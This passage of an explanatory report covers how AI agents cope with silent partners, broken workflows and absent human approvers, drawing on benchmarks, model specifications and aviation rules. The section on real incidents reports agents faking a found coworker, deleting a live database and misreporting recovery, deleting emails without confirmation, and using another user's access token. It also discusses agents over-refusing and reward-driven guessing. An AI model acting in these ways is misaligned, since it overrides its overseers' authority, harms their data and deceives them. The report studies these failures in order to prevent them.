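| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 9.0 | 24.0 | 31.1 | 0.62 |

Eleven of the models lost 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points when a colleague missed the request, and one did slightly better. Misaligned answers hurt performance far more, as plausible wrong results did in the experiments with broken tools. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were almost equally accurate with reliable colleagues, but GPT-5.6 Sol followed up on a misaligned answer in 46.6% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 90.8%.

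Asking the silent colleague again takes about one extra round, so Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered about as efficiently as possible. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 2.8 extra rounds and spent about half of them waiting. It also contacted the silent colleague more than once afterwards in 43% of tasks. Waiting didn't help in these tasks because a colleague who has overlooked a request won't answer it later, although the model had no way to determine this. If a round took two minutes, a delay of 2.8 rounds would use nearly six of the thirty minutes before the purchasing agent's deadline.

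Muse-Glimmer-30B also used many extra rounds, yet it got nearly half of the tasks wrong. In a further experiment, the researchers gave six models increasingly specific hints after the fault. Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered most of its lost accuracy once a hint identified the unanswered request. It could evidently do the task but had failed to track who had replied. A harness could easily supply this information by listing unanswered requests at the start of each turn.

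A general warning was much less useful. Adding the sentence "Some role agents may be unreliable" to the instructions of four models changed their accuracy by at most 2.2 points in any of the four versions.

### Several unreliable colleagues at once

The researchers also ran five of the models with two or three colleagues who missed the first request:

| Main agent | One colleague silent | Two silent | Three silent |
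|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.2% | 86.6% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5% | 79.4% | 47.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 55.1% | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.1% | 76.8% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1% | 33.7% | 33.8% |

For the two most accurate models, accuracy losses grew faster than the number of silent colleagues. GLM-5.3-Flash lost about 1% of its accuracy with one missed request. If each further missed request had reduced accuracy by the same share, it would still have scored about 94% with three, but it scored 70.3%. On the same assumption, Gemma 4 31B would have scored about 82%, but it scored 47.0%. Following up with one colleague is easy, but with three the agent has to remember several open requests while it processes other replies. A test with one silent partner is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will handle an outage that silences several.

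Tasks with mixed faults were harder still. In these, one colleague gave a misaligned answer, another left out a value and a third missed the request. Six models scored between 5.8% and 45.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6%, compared with the roughly 35% expected from its results for the separate faults if their effects were independent.

UnCoBench's main limitation for studying agents that lose a partner is that the silent colleague answers when asked again. The tasks therefore test patience and follow-up, but not what an agent does after a permanent loss. An agent that kept asking would score well on these tasks but could miss a real deadline. If the colleague never answered, the agent should report that it can't decide, because the task can't be solved without the missing facts. However, the mining task allows only an appointment or "Do not appoint".

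### When a message is lost inside a fixed workflow

An agent can ask again only if its workflow lets it. Companies often connect agents in a fixed order, where each one works on whatever the previous one passes along. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, interfered with messages inside such workflows. They used 100 tasks, such as shopping online, managing a website and repairing software, and compared three arrangements:

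- **Sequential.** A planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the decision.
- **Hierarchical.** A supervisor instructs the worker and judges the evidence that comes back.
- **Flat.** The agents work as in the sequential arrangement, but the worker's evidence also goes straight to the agent that makes the decision.

The effect of a lost message depended on when it disappeared. These are the success rates of DeepSeek V4 Flash on website-management tasks:

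| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for work or a tool call | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| A result returned to the workflow | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| The worker's finished evidence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.4% |

In these tasks, the worker uses its tools in a loop, so it may get another chance to see a lost result. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that had lost a tool result. A later table arrived in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. The loop has ended by the time the worker hands over its evidence, and only the flat arrangement sends a second copy of that evidence.

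Tasks set on a discussion site, in software repair and in a simulated office had no such loop, and no run succeeded after the workflow lost a request or a returned result. Zhou and colleagues found no later step that could have obtained the information again. The flat arrangement didn't help because there was no evidence yet to send by the second route.

Across all the faults, the flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of runs and the other two in just over 3%. In a matched comparison, switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%. The three models tested were relatively small, and a stronger one might make better use of the remaining information, but it still couldn't use evidence that it never receives and has no way to request.

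The failure rates partly reflect strict marking. For some tasks, Zhou and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the delivered evidence supported the answer. In one example, the final answer was right but the run failed because a verifier had accepted a message with three required fields missing. That standard is reasonable for an auditor, but it may understate how useful the workflows are to someone who only needs the answer.

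The study also shows why silent partners and partners that give bad answers need different treatment. Among failed runs with complete records, the workflow raised no immediate alarm in 76.2% of cases where part of a message was missing, compared with 2.3% for lost requests and zero for lost evidence and missed deadlines. The next agent can carry on with an incomplete message, whereas a missing one usually stops whatever was waiting for it.

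Different failures also needed different remedies. In a smaller experiment, resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% when messages went missing or arrived twice, but helped little when the evidence was bad. Checking the evidence and fetching it again raised success from 55.6% to 100% when part of it was missing. Of 106 failures, resending and ignoring duplicates alone fixed 72, and evidence checks alone fixed the other 34.

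Both remedies need a route that still works. The combined protection rescued all 18 sequential runs when a fault corrupted only the first delivery of evidence, but none when the fault also corrupted the replacement. The flat arrangement still worked in that second case, but it failed in all 18 runs when the fault reached both of its routes. The purchasing agent has the same problem if it asks the supplier's agent for a new confirmation through the same broken connection.

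### Partners that reply with errors

An earlier study by a different team, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), has a more favourable result for hierarchies. The researchers tested six systems built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. They made one agent in each team unreliable, but never silent, by either rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or using software to insert errors into its messages.

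Average performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear ones, where each agent passes its work to the next. The study's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical teams (12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of causing errors) but still ranks them as the most resilient. Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6%, and least in translation, by 4.7%.

This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, whose hierarchical workflow almost always failed, but the two studies use "hierarchical" for different designs. In the 2024 study, the agent at the top sees several agents' attempts at the same problem and can compare them. For example, one system has two debaters and a judge. Zhou and colleagues' supervisor has one worker and one route for its evidence. In both studies, the teams that coped best had a second source. A company should therefore check what happens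 when each agent in its own workflow stops, because hierarchical workflows differ in how well they cope.

The kind of second source also matters. Zhou and colleagues' flat arrangement sends the same evidence by two routes, which protects against a lost message but not against a mistake by the worker. Two debaters who work separately can offer some protection against both lost messages and mistakes, although they may make the same mistake if they run on the same model.

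Huang and colleagues also tried two ways to catch errors. They told agents to challenge one another's work and added an inspector that read and corrected every message. One programming team with a linear structure solved 76.2% of problems with no faulty agent and 43.3% with one. Adding both remedies raised the score with a faulty agent to 75.0%. But reassuring words could mislead the agents. In one example, an agent noticed a bug in some code but accepted the same bug after someone added a comment saying it had been corrected.

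In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 15 kinds of fault in three agent systems, using GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. The faults include forgotten context, impossible plans, contradictory instructions and wrong tool choices, but none involves an agent that stops replying. The closest are three routing faults, which send a message back to its sender, deliver it many times, or send it to agents it wasn't meant for.

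The researchers could test the routing faults in only one system, MetaGPT, which simulates a software company. MetaGPT still completed more than 93% of the tasks it could complete without faults, because ordinary code filtered out duplicates and loops before they reached the models. This result is encouraging for companies that build such filters, but it doesn't show how language models behave without them.

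Errors inside messages were much more damaging, and a stronger model didn't always help. Table-Critic, another of the systems, has a judge that checks answers about tables and sends bad ones back for correction. Jia and colleagues told the judge to accept answers without checking them, then inserted errors. With GPT-5, the system still succeeded on only 6.3% of the tasks it had originally completed correctly. With DeepSeek-V3, the figure was 70.6%, because that model often checked the answers despite the instruction.

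Jia and colleagues also saw agents recognise that their instructions conflicted but fail to resolve the conflict, because their system gave them no way to ask the user. An agent whose partner has disappeared can get stuck for the same reason. If the purchasing agent's harness has no function for contacting someone else, the agent can't hand the problem back, however good its judgement is.

### Dining philosophers and deadlock

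A partner may also fall silent because it is waiting for someone else. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra illustrated such deadlocks with philosophers around a table who have one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and keep it, each waits for a neighbour and nobody eats.

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play the dining philosophers. On each turn, a philosopher could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down its forks or wait. It could see who held the two forks beside it. After a philosopher ate, the game put both forks back. Each game had five philosophers and lasted at most 30 turns. The philosophers acted simultaneously in one version and one at a time in a fixed order in the other.

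| Player | Games with deadlock, acting at once | Games with deadlock, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 13.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% |

Random players often avoided deadlock because they rarely all did the same thing. Identical copies of a model tend to reach for their forks in the same pattern because they reason alike from similar positions. Even so, when all players acted at once, the groups run by GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok ate about 45% to 50% more meals per turn than the random players.

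The ranking is uncertain because each result comes from only 20 or 30 games. GPT-5.2's rate, measured at 25%, could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. The definition of deadlock is also broad, since a game counts as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and no philosopher has two, even though one of them could put its fork down on the next turn. The rates therefore measure how often a group got into a circular wait, but not how often it would have stayed in one.

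When players took turns, Claude failed for a different reason. In those games, 36% of its actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini, and no player put down a fork before the 30-turn limit. An agent can miss a deadline by waiting like this even when every partner is running.

The researchers then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all players acting at once:

| Change | Games with deadlock | Meals per turn, whole group |
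|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| Think about what the others will do | 5.0% | 0.59 |
| Sometimes wait a turn or two before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Even-numbered players take the right fork first, odd-numbered players the left | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10.0% | 1.11 |

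Communication helped only when the philosophers could respond to one another. With one round of messages, they all announced their plans at once and then had to act, even if the plans clashed. With three rounds, they could read the first plans and change their own, and they did what they had announced 76.2% of the time. Three rounds required four to five times as many model calls per game, though.

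The rule about which fork to take first needed no extra calls and produced the most meals for a group of five. It breaks the circular wait, one of the four conditions for deadlock that Coffman and colleagues identified. The agents followed it after one paragraph was added to their instructions. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the rules around a model determine whether a group deadlocks. That fits their results for Gemini, but they tried most of the changes only on that model, and the default results varied widely across the five models.

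No philosopher crashed in these games. If one disappeared while holding a fork, its neighbour could wait forever, because the rule about which fork to take first wouldn't free the fork. A lease would return the fork to the table when the time ran out. Adding such a crash to the game would be easy, and it would distinguish agents that only avoid deadlock from agents that can also recover from a lost partner.

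### Simulated businesses with unreliable suppliers

These tests last a few rounds or turns, but a business that loses a supplier may feel the effects for weeks. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and pays daily fees. The second version added difficulties such as dishonest suppliers and delays. Each model's headline score is its average over five runs.

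That score measures how well an agent runs the whole business, so it is a weak guide to how the agent handles a lost supplier. Suppose a machine earns $20 a day and stands empty for five days after its supplier closes. The agent loses $100 of the $7,300 the machine would have earned that year, or 1.4%. Slightly better prices could make up for that loss, so an agent could rank highly and still be slow to find a new supplier.

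To measure the agent's response to the supplier closing, experimenters could simulate the same year with and without the closure, running each version several times to average out the model's randomness. The difference in average profit would be the cost of the closure. They could also record how many days the agent took to notice the closure, contact a replacement and receive the first delivery from it.

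### Teams whose members come and go

Research on open ad hoc teamwork deals more directly with partners that leave. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with partners it has never practised with, and in the open version those partners can join or leave during the task. Most of this research studies agents that learn by trial and error in small games, such as one where players collect food on a grid.

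In a common method, the agent estimates what type of player each partner is from its recent moves, predicts what the partners will do next, and chooses its own move to suit the predicted moves of the whole group. The neural network represents the team as a graph, with a point for each player and connections between the points. When a player leaves, its point disappears and the network can still process the rest, so the agent doesn't need a separate strategy for every team size. Training also includes arrivals and departures, so the agent can learn, for example, to give up on food that takes two players to lift when it has no partner to help.

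Language-model agents, by contrast, can take on a new task without training on it, but they then have no practised response to a partner's departure. The agents playing philosophers in DPBench, for example, had no training on the game and received only a written description of its rules.

Some of the ideas should still apply. An agent could keep a record of how each partner behaves, update it after every exchange, and use it to set that partner's timeout. It could also recalculate what the remaining team can achieve whenever a member drops out. If the courier's agent leaves but the supplier's agent remains, the company may still be able to buy the laptops and collect them itself.

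In most of these games, the agent can see which players are still on the grid, so it knows at once when one has left. The purchasing agent gets no such signal when a supplier's agent shuts down, so the results apply less easily to the hardest part of its problem, which is noticing that its counterpart has gone.

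## When the missing counterpart is the human in charge

The purchasing agent can look for a replacement if the price tool or the supplier's agent disappears, but if the finance manager disappears at 4:30, there may be nobody else who can give approval.

### Information and permission

An agent may need information or permission from the person in charge. If it needs to know whether the new staff need 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory, it may find the answer in last year's order or get it from the IT department. But it can't get permission to spend $36,000 on 40 laptops by doing research.

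We can tell the two apart by imagining that the agent already knew what the manager would answer. It would have no reason to ask her about memory, but it would still have to ask about the money. Being 95% sure that she would approve helps the agent plan but doesn't give it the right to buy. OpenAI takes the same view in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The company tells GPT not to treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

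If the company has named a deputy, the deputy can sometimes give the permission instead. The agent can look up who the deputy is but can't appoint one. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, if an agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved. If the supplier's agent writes "your finance manager has already agreed to this", the purchasing agent still has to check with her.

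Most requests mix the two. The manager will want to know whether the price is good and whether the company still needs 40 laptops. The agent can collect those answers while she is away, so that when she returns she can decide in two minutes instead of twenty.

### Can silence ever count as consent?

The simplest rule is that an agent can never treat a manager's silence as approval. The agent can't tell whether a silent manager agrees, objects but is on a plane, or never received the message. If silence counted as approval, the agent could also get its way more often by asking when the manager is unlikely to answer.

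The difficult cases are those in which waiting does damage. Suppose an agent discovers that a faulty program is paying the same invoice every ten minutes, and nobody who controls payments is answering. Pausing the program would prevent more duplicate payments, and the manager could restart it with one click. If the agent has authority to pause payments, waiting would be hard to defend. An agent without that authority has a worse problem, which the company could best have solved earlier by giving it permission to pause payments but not to make them.

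Doctors face a similar problem when an unconscious patient needs surgery. In many countries, the law lets them operate if the treatment is urgent, they can't reach anyone entitled to decide for the patient, and they know of no earlier refusal. Their permission comes from the law rather than from the patient's silence, and it covers only treatment that can't wait.

I think the rule still holds in these cases, but it should add that a person can decide in advance what should happen if she doesn't respond. The finance manager could tell the agent to buy anything under $40,000 if she hasn't objected within 15 minutes, and that instruction would then be her consent.

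Suppose she would refuse 10% of orders and answers 70% of requests in time. If unanswered orders go ahead, 3% of all orders will be purchases she would have refused. If unanswered orders stop, there will be no such purchases, but the company will miss 27% of orders, all of which she would have approved. Letting them go ahead is cheaper if a bad purchase costs less than nine times as much as a missed one. But these figures are averages. If unanswered orders go ahead and her email fails for an afternoon, every order that afternoon will go through without review.

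If an agent writes "I'll go ahead at 4:50 unless I hear from you" and the human in charge doesn't reply, the agent still isn't authorised to go ahead, because it set that condition by itself.

The harness can make the same mistake without the model knowing. If it is set to return "approved" when a request for approval times out, it treats every unanswered request as consent. It should instead send the model a message saying that nobody answered.

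### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's 2026 constitution says that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. Claude should look for ways to reduce the delay, such as getting a question to someone or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse, and should keep working usefully in the meantime. The constitution also says that the moment before a destructive action is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

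OpenAI relied more on explicit limits. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* required the model and the user to share a "scope of autonomy", which covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, how much time and money it may use, and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI has since revised the document, and on 29 October 2026 reorganised it around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. Mowshowitz compared the new text with an earlier one and considers the two similar in philosophy and in practice. In Mowshowitz's view, the new text is still a set of rules, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue.

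| Question | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| When should the model pause? | Above all before destructive actions; otherwise it should look for ways to keep working | At points fixed in the agreed scope (2025). An agent that pays invoices automatically should ask first if the bank details have changed (2026) |
| What about reversible steps? | They are a way to continue without an answer | The model should prefer them, and prepare for irreversible ones with backups, trial runs and notes on how to undo the damage (2025) |
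| May it exceed its limits? | No. Reporting that the task can't be done is better than getting around a safeguard | No, not even when going beyond them looks better for the user (2025). It may not get around a restriction by delegating (2026) |
| What if nobody is following the work? | Bring it to an orderly close, or get a person's attention before continuing | Every scope has a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope (2025) |

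The last row shows the clearest difference. Anthropic relies on Claude to detect that everyone has stopped paying attention, while OpenAI's timer works even if the model doesn't detect this, provided the harness enforces the timer. But a timer can't distinguish abandoned work from work that is going well while its owner sleeps. The two methods would work well together, with a timer as the outer limit and the model free to stop sooner.

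*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the invoice example, which shows that a standing permission covers only the circumstances the person had in mind. The example is easy because changed bank details are a well-known sign of fraud. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A difficult version would have a genuine invoice, a penalty for paying after 5 p.m. and a manager who doesn't reply.

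The October 2026 revision also changed the section on controlling side effects from a root-level rule, which nobody outside OpenAI could override, to a user-level default, which a user can explicitly set aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he also passes on an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit. It could matter when the user is away. If she told the agent in the morning not to worry about side effects, that instruction may still apply at 4:30, after something she didn't foresee has happened. A related rule, that the model should treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a test, stays at root level. An agent therefore can't excuse an unapproved order by deciding that the silent manager is probably part of a simulation.

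Neither company specifies how long an agent should wait for an answer, how many ways of reaching a person count as a proper attempt, or what to do if the safest available step itself needs approval. That is reasonable for documents that cover everything from homework to software engineering. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* cites unforeseen situations as a reason for the revision, because models have to use judgement where their instructions don't cover the case. It leaves these details to the company that runs a purchasing agent.

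A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules and found significant gaps. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Spec.

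### How pilots and drones behave after losing contact

Aviation has had to write down what happens when the person giving instructions goes silent. The US rule, section 91.185 of the federal aviation regulations, applies to pilots who fly under instrument flight rules, which means that they follow clearances from air traffic controllers and can navigate without seeing the ground. eCFR's *IFR operations* gives the text. If the radio fails and the pilot can see well enough to fly visually, she continues that way and lands as soon as practicable. Otherwise the rule settles her route, her altitude and her timing:

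- **Route.** She flies the route that controllers last assigned. If they were steering her by radar, she goes directly to the point they had named. If she has no assigned route, she takes the one they told her to expect, and failing that, the one in her flight plan.
- **Altitude.** On each stretch she flies at the highest of the altitude last assigned, the altitude controllers told her to expect, and the minimum for that stretch. If her assigned altitude is 7,000 feet and the minimum over a mountain range is 9,000, she climbs to 9,000 for the mountains and then returns to 7,000.
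- **Timing.** If her clearance ends at the point where the approach to the airport begins, she starts down as close as possible to the time at which controllers told her to expect further clearance. If they gave no time, she uses the arrival time calculated from her flight plan.

If a strong tailwind brings a pilot to that point at 3:30 when her plan gives 3:40, the timing rule has her circle for ten minutes, even though her radio is broken. The controllers can't ask her what she intends to do, so they need to be able to calculate it. The FAA's *Section 4. Two‐way Radio Communications Failure* confirms that they handle traffic assuming she is following section 91.185, so they can keep other aircraft away from the approach at 3:40. Both sides learned the rule before the flight, so they can coordinate without another message.

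The pilot isn't treating silence as consent, either. Controllers cleared her for a route while the radio worked, and the regulation covers the rest.

This works under conditions that an AI agent may not meet. The pilot has a clearance or a filed plan to fall back on. Controllers usually notice that she has stopped answering, and can often still follow her on radar. She is also trained and licensed, which matters because the FAA leaves it to her to judge whether the failure is an emergency. If it is, she may deviate from the rules as far as the emergency requires.

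I would hesitate to give a purchasing agent the same exception, because an agent told to get a discount can mistake a 5 p.m. deadline for an emergency. The company could list the real emergencies in advance, such as a payment that keeps repeating, along with what the agent may do about each.

Drones are closer to AI agents, because the person in charge isn't on board and software has to carry out the plan. Operators call the loss of the control signal "lost link". Before take-off, they program what the aircraft will do if that happens, such as fly to a chosen point, circle there in case the signal comes back, and then return or land. Operators of large drones tell air traffic control about this plan beforehand, and the aircraft can broadcast transponder code 7400 to show that it has lost its link. Many consumer drones simply climb to a preset height after a few seconds without a signal, fly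 straight back to where they took off, and land.

That is predictable, but it depends on old information still being right. If the owner launched the drone from a boat, the boat may have moved, and if the preset height is 30 metres, a 40-metre building may be in the way. Procedures written for one drone can also conflict when many lose contact together. If fifty delivery drones return to the same roof at once, they have a problem that none would have had alone, like the robotaxis that all asked for help in the same blackout.

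A company could apply the main idea by telling its suppliers what its purchasing agent does when the human approver is absent. If a supplier's agent has been told that the purchasing agent will ask for a hold and let it lapse at 10 a.m. unless a person confirms, it can plan for that. It would have less reason to keep pressing for an answer at 4:55 or to treat the delay as a refusal.

### What agents have done when nobody answered

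The best-known case comes from 2024, when agents were much weaker. *TheAgentCompany*, by Xu, Song and colleagues, gave agents 175 office tasks in a simulated software company, where they could question coworkers played by other language models over chat. In one task, an agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to ask, so it renamed another user after the missing coworker and carried on as if it had found him.

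Renaming the user made the next step of the task look possible, but it didn't give the agent the information it needed. If the missing colleague had been an approver, the same trick would have produced a forged approval. We can't tell from one episode how often agents do this, and the best agent in the first version of that study completed only about a quarter of the tasks.

Later incidents involve much more capable agents, but in most of them the agent never properly asked. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. Lemkin was at his computer and could have answered a question, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, without asking. It then told him wrongly that he couldn't restore the data.

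In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, told an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her confirmation. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to save space, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails, and she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation. A delete tool that required her confirmation would have enforced the rule even after the instruction was lost.

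Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, also from February 2026, describes a model that needed to log in to the code-hosting site GitHub but had no credentials. It searched for some, found an access token that it knew belonged to a different user, and used it. The model treated its lack of permission as a gap in its information that more searching could fill.

These cases are a biased sample, because people publicise the disasters and not the times an agent waited for a reply. Controlled tests are scarce, and the experiments with broken tools and silent partners don't quite test what an agent does when the person in charge is missing. Kaynar and colleagues included refused permissions among the faults they tested, but a refusal is a clear answer, whereas an agent whose manager doesn't reply can persuade itself that she would have agreed. The silent colleagues in UnCoBench held information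 rather than the authority to approve the agent's actions.

So nobody can yet reliably say how often a strong agent of late 2026 would buy the laptops without approval. But the incidents show that a capable agent can get past an approval rule by ignoring it, losing track of it or finding someone else's key. A company therefore has good reason to put the limit in the payment system as well as in the agent's instructions.

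### The purchasing agent without its approver

At 4:30 the agent asks the finance manager to approve the $36,000 laptop order. By 4:40 she hasn't replied, even on a second channel, and neither has her named deputy. Without the discount, the laptops would cost $40,000. The supplier will take returns for a 15% fee, or $5,400, and for $100 it will hold the laptops at the discounted price until 10 a.m.

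Suppose there is a 90% chance that the manager would approve the order and a 95% chance that she or her deputy will answer before 10 a.m.

| Option | Average saving | What the company can undo | Does the agent have the authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, and let the offer lapse | $0 | It can still buy later, at the full price | Yes |
| Buy now | $3,060 | It can return the laptops for $5,400 | No, the order exceeds $10,000 |
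| Place a hold | $3,320 | Everything except the $100 | Only if its instructions cover holds and small fees |

Buying saves $4,000 in nine cases out of ten and costs $5,400 in the tenth, an average saving of $3,060. The hold always costs $100 and saves $4,000 only if someone answers in time and approves, which happens in 85.5% of cases, so its average saving is $3,320. With these figures, the hold is both the cheapest and the most cautious choice.

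That is partly luck. If returns were free, buying would be easy to reverse and would save $3,600 on average, $280 more than the hold. The agent still wouldn't be allowed to buy, because the limit on its authority doesn't depend on what returns cost.

Before accepting the hold, the agent should also check whether the $10,000 limit covers all commitments or only payments. If it covers all commitments, the agent needs the company to have authorised holds beforehand. If the company hasn't, the agent should refuse the hold, report what the offer was worth and suggest a rule allowing holds. The agent should also check that the hold simply expires at 10 a.m., so that the decision stays with the manager. If it becomes an order unless someone cancels it, the hold is a delayed purchase, and the company will own 40 laptops that nobody approved if she is still away in the morning.

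Software can enforce the last step. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends that tools prepare an action, then check that it is still authorised before completing it. The purchasing tool would prepare the order at 4:40 and check the approval system for a valid approval before paying. If the deputy approved at 9:30 and the manager withdrew the approval at 9:40, a payment attempted at 9:45 would fail. The drawback is that someone has to build this division into every tool.

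### More initiative, or more careful stopping?

An agent that stops too readily is expensive. If the purchasing agent abandons one discount a week at $4,000 each, the company loses about $200,000 a year, and no single loss is large enough for anyone to investigate. Stopping too readily can also weaken oversight. OpenAI warned in its 2025 Model Spec that if an agent's scope is so narrow that it must confirm trivial actions, people could learn to confirm everything automatically. A manager who gets 60 requests a day may start approving them without reading, or switch the agent to "always allow", so she would have more control if she got five and read them. In a separate account of its approach, OpenAI also expects agents to fill in details that their instructions leave out, while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

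This is a good argument for wider permissions, but a weak reason to let the agent widen them itself while the manager is away. A mistake would also last longest during her absence, because she is the person most likely to notice if the agent has misread the offer or if the supplier's "5 p.m. deadline" is a trick to rush the buyer. The company can widen the agent's permissions on an ordinary day, after reviewing which of its past requests she approved.

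Stopping needs as much planning as acting, because it has side effects too. Suppose an agent pays 120 employees in batches of 40, with a person approving each batch. If the approver disappears after the first batch, the agent shouldn't pay the other 80 people. But if it stops without telling anyone, those employees may not find out they haven't been paid until their rent is due. The agent should record who has been paid, make sure a restart can't pay anyone twice, and tell the payroll department how long remains before the bank's cut-off.

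To stop carefully in the laptop case, the agent should leave the manager a short message with the price, the number of laptops on hold, the 10 a.m. expiry, the people it tried to reach, and a plain statement that it has bought nothing.

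## Training and testing agents for missing counterparts

An agent that can't get a price from a missing counterpart may say so or make one up, and its training affects which it does. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The scoring rule therefore has to score an honest report higher than a bad guess.

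### When an honest report pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *c*, and an honest report of failure earns *r*. If the agent's guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. Reporting is better when

*r* > *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* < (*r* + *c*)/(1 + *c*).

| Reward for reporting, *r* | Cost of a wrong answer, *c* | Report when *p* is below |
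|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, so guessing never loses |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 |

Training can nearly eliminate honest reports if it scores them no better than wrong answers. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two scoring rules. Both gave −1 for a wrong answer, but the first also gave −1 for declining to answer, while the second gave 0. The model soon almost never declined under the first rule but still declined some questions under the second.

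The second rule has a threshold of 0.5, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. That is far too low for some jobs. At the earlier costs of $20 for an honest failure and $500 for a fabricated price, the purchasing agent should report the failure unless it is at least 96% sure of the price. An agent trained with the second rule would state any price that was more likely right than wrong.

Raising the penalty doesn't reliably produce the threshold that the formula gives. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The untrained model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so declining an average problem should score higher than answering it once the penalty exceeds 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

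| Penalty for a wrong answer | Problems declined after 100 training steps |
|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 6% |
| 9.38 | At least 99% (two runs) |

With a penalty of 2.93, the model still answered nearly every problem, perhaps because 100 steps were too few. With a penalty of 9.38, it learned to decline in general without learning which problems it should decline. It should have kept answering problems on which it was at least 90% likely to be right, but it declined even those that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts.

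### How an agent learns to give up

Setting the reward for reporting too high also discourages an agent from looking for another way to finish the task. Suppose the price tool has failed and there is a 70% chance that a second catalogue exists. A search will find it if it exists, but the extra steps reduce the agent's reward by 0.1. If the search fails, the agent can still report and earn *r*.

The agent earns 0.7 + 0.3*r* − 0.1 on average if it searches, and *r* if it reports immediately. It should therefore search when *r* is below about 0.86 and report immediately when *r* is above that. For example, searching earns it an average of 0.66 when *r* is 0.2, and 0.87 when *r* is 0.9.

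The designer of a training task knows whether a second catalogue exists, so they can write a scoring rule that rewards a report only when there isn't one. Reporting immediately then scores 0.3*r* on average, and searching scores 0.6 more, whatever *r* is. The agent is rewarded for correctly concluding that no route is left, which it can do only by searching.

The training method can also teach an agent to report failure on tasks it can't yet do instead of learning to do them. One common method generates a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose seven attempts give wrong answers and score −1, while the eighth reports failure. The report is above average even if it scores −0.9, so training makes reports more likely on every task the agent can't yet do. *KARL* (2026) found that this can happen early in training and become irreversible.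 Once all eight attempts report failure, they have the same score and the agent learns nothing from the group.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically. Its remedy resembles earlier work that rewards the model both for correct answers and for stating its confidence accurately. The purchasing agent's harness could then require a minimum confidence for a price, and the company could change that minimum without retraining the model.

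### Training on injected faults

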